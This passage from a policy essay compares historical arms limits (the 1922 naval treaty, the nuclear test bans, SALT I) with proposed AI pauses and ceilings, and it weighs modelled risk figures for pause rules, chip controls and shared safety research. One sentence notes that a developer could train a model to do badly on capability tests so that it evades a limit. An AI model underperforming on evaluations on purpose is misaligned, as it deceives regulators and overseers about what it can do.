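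The Washington naval treaty of 1922 froze fleets at a fixed ratio, with Japan at 60% of the American level. Japan accepted this because it expected to do worse in a race. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States also promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. The race was also expensive. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, an American assessment, suggested that less naval competition might save Japan from ruin.

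An arms freeze can benefit the trailing state if the leader has much more industry and would otherwise extend its lead. Beijing would have the same reason to accept an AI freeze if it expected the American lead to grow.

The treaty worked as a limit on battleships. Neither the United States nor Japan started building one while it was in force, from August 1923 to December 1936. But it allowed any number of smaller warships, as long as each stayed under 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than eight inches. All the main navies began building cruisers close to those limits. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to restrict them, mainly because the United States and Britain disagreed about what kinds of cruiser to allow.

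The 1930 London treaty extended the limits to smaller warships. It allowed Japan about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. These terms were better overall than the 60% Japan had accepted for battleships, but many of its officers were furious that it hadn't gained more. Opposition to the limits had grown throughout the 1920s, especially on the Naval General Staff, and *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes how it led to a fierce clash within the navy over the London terms. In 1934 the navy demanded parity with the United States, and Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

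In the race that followed, Japan's navy reached about 70% of the size of the American one by the end of 1941, but its planners expected that figure to fall to about 30% by 1944 as new American ships entered service. That expected decline was one reason Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, along with an American oil embargo and Japan's war in China.

Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, attributes the withdrawal to weak civilian control of the navy. This differs from the usual lesson, that a permanent second place breeds resentment until the trailing state breaks out. Fatton argues that the navy was doing its job when it opposed limits that it thought endangered the country. The failure lay with Japan's civilian leaders, who should have put diplomacy first but couldn't overrule the navy because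 of flaws in the political system that dated back to the nineteenth century. On this view, the same ratio might have lasted in a country whose government controlled its armed forces. That is hard to test, but it explains what the size of the gap alone can't, which is why the Japanese government accepted 60% in 1922 and rejected a better overall position in 1936.

### The test bans of 1963 and 1996

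In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three had already carried out many such tests and could keep testing underground. The treaty was harder on newcomers, because a country's first test is much easier to do in the open air.

China, which had no bomb yet, denounced the treaty as a fraud that would preserve the existing powers' monopoly, refused to sign, and tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. It had a hydrogen bomb within three years. France, which had first tested in 1960, also stayed out. The American government had expected China's bomb. During the treaty talks, President Kennedy told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop it or let the United States do so, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

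China and France both tested nuclear weapons while the next ban was being negotiated, then signed it. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and negotiations on a ban on all nuclear explosions began in 1994. China kept testing until 29 July 1996. France broke off its own moratorium and carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, and neither has announced a test since.

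Of the four cases, nuclear testing comes closest to a ceiling. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had tested the most, had stopped by the end of 1992. China and France tested again after that, and then all five countries accepted the same limit. China didn't follow the leaders in 1992, but their restraint didn't stop it from joining later.

A trailing power may accept limits before it catches up, as China did when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. China had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and had far fewer warheads. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that the ban denied China military options it would have liked to keep, and that China signed largely because it cared about its standing among other countries and didn't want to be blamed for blocking a popular treaty.

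Johnston's account is reasonably consistent with the timing of the last tests. China seems to have wanted enough data to trust its weapons, rather than as much as the Americans had. Once it had that, diplomatic pressure could persuade it to accept a limit. A trailing state may therefore accept a limit well before parity if it thinks it has enough.

States further behind reacted to the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty much as China had to the 1963 test ban. India refused to sign, objecting that the treaty let the five established nuclear powers keep their arsenals. It carried out a series of nuclear tests in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Thirty years after the signing, the treaty still isn't in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

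### SALT I, 1972

The best evidence that catching up helps is that the Soviet Union accepted in 1972 an arms limit close to the one it had refused in 1964. In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The United States then had more than 800 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 200. The Soviet Union declined the freeze, which would have left it with roughly a quarter as many of these missiles as the United States.

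The United States stopped building more launchers, staying at the 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles it had reached in 1967. The Soviet Union had about as many by 1969, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began, and about 1,500 by 1972. It kept building after it drew level because the American limit was voluntary and didn't apply to it.

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, known together as SALT I. One, a treaty, restricted missile defences. The other, a five-year interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers, including those already under construction.

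| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missiles on submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each side could put more missiles on submarines, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only if it retired older launchers, so the totals stayed the same.

The Soviet Union was now ahead in launchers, but the United States was ahead in almost everything that the interim agreement left out. It had more long-range bombers, and it had begun to fit each missile with several warheads that could hit different targets. It had about 5,700 warheads, including bombs carried by aircraft, to the Soviet Union's 2,500. The two forces were equal only in that each could destroy the other country even if the other struck first.

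Parity was one of several changes since 1964. Both countries now had satellites that could count missile silos, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, credits this kind of monitoring with building trust. The Soviet Union also had a new reason to want better relations with Washington, since its troops had fought Chinese troops on their shared border in 1969 and Nixon had visited Beijing three months before the Moscow summit.

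Historians also doubt that American leaders had come to accept equality. James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2018) that Nixon still believed in nuclear superiority but faced a Congress unwilling to pay for it, particularly for missile defences. John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that the Nixon administration used the talks to compete, seeking to stop the growth in Soviet launchers while the United States kept improving its technology. On either account, the United States signed because it was doing badly in the launcher race and expected to stay ahead in other areas.

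Soviet catch-up was still probably necessary for this agreement, though not sufficient. If the Soviet Union had remained at 200 missiles, Nixon would have had little reason to seek a freeze, and Brezhnev would have had good reason to refuse one.

The effect on the race was limited. A 1972 study for the House of Representatives, now on GovInfo, expressed hope that the end of the "deadly, costly competition" might be in sight, but each side added warheads to the launchers it was allowed. Within a few years the Soviet Union began to deploy its own multiple-warhead missiles, which made its larger number of launchers a serious worry for American planners. Congress had already asked for future treaties to give the two sides equal numbers. SALT II did so in 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Senate never ratified it.

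### Why AI is harder to limit

Battleships were easy to monitor because they took years to build in shipyards that foreign agents could observe, and the 1922 treaty required each country to report when it laid a new ship's keel and how large the ship would be. Satellites could count missile silos, and seismometers around the world can detect a large nuclear test. Even so, some countries cheated by small amounts. Several Japanese cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by about 1,000 tons. Satellite images of a data centre, by contrast, can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training an AI model that breaks a limit.

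Under the treaty, a country disposing of a battleship had 18 months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Everyone could then be sure that the ship was gone, but a company that deletes a model may have a copy on another disk. Copying also lets a rival catch up faster. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed four years to build the reactors and factories for a bomb, whereas a rival that steals a model needs only chips to run it.

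AI capability is also harder to define than tonnage. The negotiators of 1922 and 1972 limited things they could count, and the competition moved to things they had not counted, cruisers after 1922 and warheads after 1972. A limit on training compute would invite the same response, since developers could improve their training methods or let each model work longer on each problem. A limit on measured capability would prevent some of these workarounds, but a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests.

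Limits on weapons also saved governments money, which was part of their appeal to Japan in 1922. A pause in AI would cost companies revenue and deny their customers better products. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, so a government that signed a pause would have to impose it on businesses that wanted to continue.

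Perhaps the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a country gains little from more warheads once it can survive an attack and destroy its attacker in return. That helps explain how the Soviet Union could accept having fewer warheads than the United States in 1972, and how China could sign a test ban after 45 tests. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being worth having. If there is no such point, a trailing state might never feel it had enough, and a leader that let it catch up would have less reason to expect it to stop there.

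## Can a pause be designed so that catch-up does not defeat it?

A leader that slows down alone can keep more of its lead by choosing carefully when to slow and restarting before its rival catches up. It can also hold the rival back, but that prevents the catch-up that made a ceiling look fair.

### Four ways to slow American companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary halt, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. The project sees this as a stopgap while regulators prepare something better.

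Another option is to set the minimum compute shares described earlier, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Requiring publication avoids this problem, because a company that used its safety share to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors.

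The government could instead let companies use an AI model in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get each model before companies used it to help build the next one. This old-models rule slows progress most when models are improving fastest.

The project prefers a cap on risk, if regulators can make it work. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might set the limit at 1% existential risk per month. The project acknowledges that this is enormous. American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But a risk cap would reward companies for using safer methods or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, as well as for slowing down.

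None of these options would bind China, but the project expects all of them to slow China somewhat by giving its developers less to copy.

### Would a restart come in time?

The AI Futures Project would have the United States speed up again if China was about to dominate. This works only if the United States can notice China's progress and restart its own research before China catches up.

Suppose that China starts six months behind and would catch a halted United States in 12 months, as in the earlier example where copying supplies 80% of its progress. Suppose also, using invented delays, that Chinese labs' best work becomes visible after three months and that American companies need three months to restart. To be training again by month 12, the companies would need the order to restart in month nine, when the latest evidence of Chinese progress would date from month six. That evidence would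 show China still behind by almost a third of the original gap, so it might not convince a government that Chinese dominance was imminent.

If Washington waited for evidence that China had caught up, American companies would restart in month 18, six months late. China would then be 1.2 points ahead, a gap the United States could close in about six weeks at its old speed. But if copying supplied only half of China's progress, China would catch up after about eight months. The same delays would then leave China three points ahead, and the United States would need six months to recover. The plan is therefore safest against a rival that makes little progress without copying the leader.

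The leader would also restart with more chips than it had when it stopped. The AI Futures Project worries that compute left unused during a long international pause could cause a burst of very fast progress afterwards, which is why it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in Plan A. It thinks the problem matters less for a short domestic pause.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that the extra chips can even help. In its scenario, AI develops over 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the leader then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of pausing early could disappear if rushing is especially dangerous in itself.

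### How the rules compare if the follower keeps racing

Gan's paper on agreements tests similar rules against a follower that never slows down. It uses the same 18-month scenario, in which the leader's systems have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if the leader develops them at full speed. The follower starts six months behind, would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted, and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Many of these inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and none are measurements.

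The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country. One column assumes the country that finishes first ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. The second column assumes both countries continue until they finish.

| What the countries do | First to finish ends the danger | Both carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
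| Leader pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader puts 5% of compute into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader follows an old-models rule | 87% | 97% |
| Leader follows a risk cap | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The risk falls to 29% if the leader moves its research compute into safety during a pause, but is still 71% if it only serves customers. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest option, the leader would only serve customers. The project would like to add safety research but thinks this would complicate enforcement.

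Slowing down more isn't always safer. When the leader cuts capability research from 5% of its compute to 0.85%, total risk rises from 41% to 67%. The leader's own systems become less dangerous, but the leader takes 47 months to finish, and the follower's systems are a threat for much longer.

Gan also tests an alternative to a pause. The leader raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25% by taking compute from customers, while leaving capability research unchanged. The risk falls from 80% to 57%, and the follower gains no ground. This is the only rule in Gan's comparison that makes AI safer without shrinking the lead.

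Most of these benefits depend on the assumption that the first country to finish will end the danger. If it doesn't, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The assumption is also awkward for anyone who cares about fairness, because if the leader wins and ends the danger by stopping the trailing state's programme, the trailing state never catches up.

### Why slowing late can backfire

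In Gan's scenario, if the leader has no rival, the old-models rule lowers its risk from 75% to 68% and the risk cap lowers it to 65%. If a follower is racing the leader, the old-models rule raises the total risk from 80% to 87% and the risk cap raises it to 97%.

This is because the risk cap does little until around month 13 of 18, when a leader at full speed would first exceed it. After that, the leader moves slowly through the most dangerous levels while the follower catches up. Two countries then have extremely dangerous systems at once, and the follower knows less about controlling them. The chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13% in a race to 47% under the risk cap and 36% under the old-models rule. Minimum compute shares avoid much of this problem because they slow the leader from the start. They also do well because they put five times as much compute into safety.

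The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late. It argues that stronger models make each month of safety research more valuable, and it criticises fixed compute shares for putting most of the extra time where models are weaker. Gan's main scenario leaves out this advantage by assuming that safety research never becomes more productive. In that scenario, a risk cap cuts the risk by 11 points and compute shares cut it by 59. In a version without a rival where the productivity of safety research triples, the figures are 65 and 63. Whether it is wise to slow down late therefore depends partly on how much more productive safety research becomes, which nobody has measured. The project accepts that it also depends on security, because if rivals can easily steal or distil models, it may be better to use the extra time while the models are weaker.

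Gan's test does not settle how well the project's exact proposals would work. The 87% figure appears to come from a 21-month old-models rule, the version that gives the same 68% result without a rival. A nine-month rule would slow the leader less.

A risk cap has a more basic problem when a rival is only a year from catching up, because nobody can know in advance how long the cap will delay the leader. Gan sets the cap so that the leader is delayed by 12 months. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Setting compute shares instead would make the length of the delay known in advance, though the level of risk would then be uncertain.

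### Spending the lead at the start

Gan also asks whether a leader could promise both to keep monthly risk under a low cap and to delay no more than 12 months. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody had done any safety research. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months even with all the leader's compute, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The leader has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work can't be finished in 30 months, and no rule can keep both promises.

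One policy that can keep catch-up from defeating a pause is for the leader to use its whole lead at the beginning. For 12 months it puts all its compute into safety. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half of its compute a year earlier takes only an eighth. The leader then follows its original capability path exactly a year late and uses the remaining compute for more safety work.

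This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% if the assumption is right. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive without public money. A milder version starts with 7.5 months of pure safety work and then serves some customers. Customers lose about 4% of the value they would otherwise get over five years, but this version needs safety research to be as productive as assumed, and even then the risk is 8%.

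These low figures leave out the danger from the follower's own systems, because the calculation represents a rival only through the 12-month limit. In Gan's comparison with a racing follower, a 12-month pause with safety research left a risk of 29%.

### Protecting the lead during a pause

A leader can pause for longer if it slows its rival. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the spread of ideas to the follower adds 2.9 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. If the leader uses the extra time to extend its pause, the risk falls from 29% to 18% in the first case and to 24% in the second.

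The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects larger gains. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and could have well over 100 times as much with tighter controls, which would add several months to its lead. Blocking distillation could add about seven more months, according to an estimate from American industry, which would benefit from the policy. In the best case, IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years. These figures describe the lead while both countries keep developing AI, so they don't measure how long the United States would stay ahead if it paused.

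China gets around chip controls in several ways. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage shrinks to about tenfold in practice because China buys, rents and smuggles foreign chips, and may have some made abroad through front companies. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chip controls still make distillation less useful, because a small model can learn only so much from a much larger one.

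Protecting model weights is more urgent than either, because theft could erase the lead at once. IFP says AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. It cites RAND's estimate that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a prototype and $277 million to $345 million at full scale. Securing the much larger data centres used for training would presumably cost far more.

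### The same months, counted twice

These protections make a pause more tolerable for the leader, but they also revive the charge that a pause entrenches the leader's advantage. A ceiling was supposed to answer that charge by letting trailing states advance while the leader waited. Halving copying would gain Washington 2.9 months by making Beijing wait that much longer for equality.

In the example where China starts six points behind and gets 80% of its progress from copying, it catches up after a year. If the United States stopped all copying on the first day, China would still be 3.6 points behind then. A one-year ceiling with perfect security would therefore be much closer to a freeze than to the equal limit its supporters describe.

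Security against model theft is easy to justify, because no state has a fair claim to steal another's model and better security also keeps weights away from criminals. The case for blocking distillation through fraudulent accounts is similar, although companies also learn from each other's products legitimately. Chip controls are the hardest to reconcile with a promise to let trailing states catch up, because they hold back those states' own research.

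A leader that wanted Beijing to accept a ceiling could therefore tighten security and relax chip controls somewhat. Gan's figures partly support this, since halving copying gains more than twice as much time as halving the growth of research capacity. But a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months without copying anything, so the leader couldn't relax the controls very far. IFP would tighten both security and chip controls.

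States far behind would also pay for these protections. Many use Chinese open-weight models, which might improve more slowly if American companies blocked distillation.

### Sharing safety research

One way to reduce the conflict is to help the trailing state become safer without making it much stronger. The AI Futures Project's rule on published safety research would do this, since Chinese developers could read the results. IFP suggests that the United States and China jointly write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid AI progress. Gan proposes a treaty term that commits both countries to equal safety research and lets each check the other's.

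Sharing safety progress matters most if the first country to finish doesn't end the danger. In that case, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe without sharing, but 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In an all-out race, the same sharing lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%, because the leader has made much less progress to share.

This doesn't settle the complaint about entrenchment, because the trailing state would be safer but still behind. But published safety work would probably help China catch up a little. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% share for safety research would advance capabilities about as much as the 5% that companies keep for capability research. The project proposes that everyone publish all AI research under an international deal, which would do far more to close the gap, but it is wary of the United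 States doing that alone.

### Access to finished models

The leader could also let trailing states use its best models without giving them the means to build their own. This would most help the states that catch up slowest, such as the third state in the earlier example, which needs seven years to reach the ceiling by itself.

No plan for a pause in this debate seems to include guaranteed access. The AI Futures Project would set aside 70% of capacity for customers, which would keep existing models on sale but wouldn't reserve any of that capacity for other countries. IFP wants companies to move resources from dangerous research into wider use of AI, and it treats American technology as something to bargain with.

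*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries deciding whether to race to superintelligence, and finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. Reliable access might reduce that advantage if it assured the trailing state that it would share the benefits whoever finished first.

Access to a leader's models is hard to make reliable. A leader that runs the models in its own data centres can cut off a trailing state during a dispute, and the trailing state can use its access to distil them. Putting the weights in the trailing state's data centres would make access harder to withdraw, but it would also make the weights easier to steal. So access is a better offer to a small country that mainly wants to use AI than to China, which wants independence from American suppliers.

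### A ceiling that rises

A ceiling could also rise on a schedule announced in advance. The leader would give up less progress, and Washington couldn't lift the limit just because China was getting close.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a similar limit on the capability of the AI that companies use in their research, and this limit could rise over time. Under the nine-month version, each new model becomes available for research on a predictable date. But this rule doesn't limit how capable new models can be, and the August version would apply only to American companies. Fudenberg and Koh model a restraint that is closer to a rising ceiling, because its limit rises with safety knowledge, but they present it as something self-interested companies might do, not as a treaty.

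Raising the ceiling on a fixed schedule could allow dangerous models if safety research fell behind. Governments could instead raise it only when assessors found it safe, but they would then have to agree on the assessors. The AI Futures Project expects this to be harder for the United States and China together than for the United States alone.

A rising ceiling is also harder to reach. If the ceiling in the three-state example rose by 5 points a year from 100, the second state would reach it after 18 months instead of 12, and the third after 14 years instead of seven. If it rose by 10 points a year, the second state would need three years. The third state, which also gains 10 points a year, would stay 70 points below the ceiling for as long as the ceiling rose at that rate.
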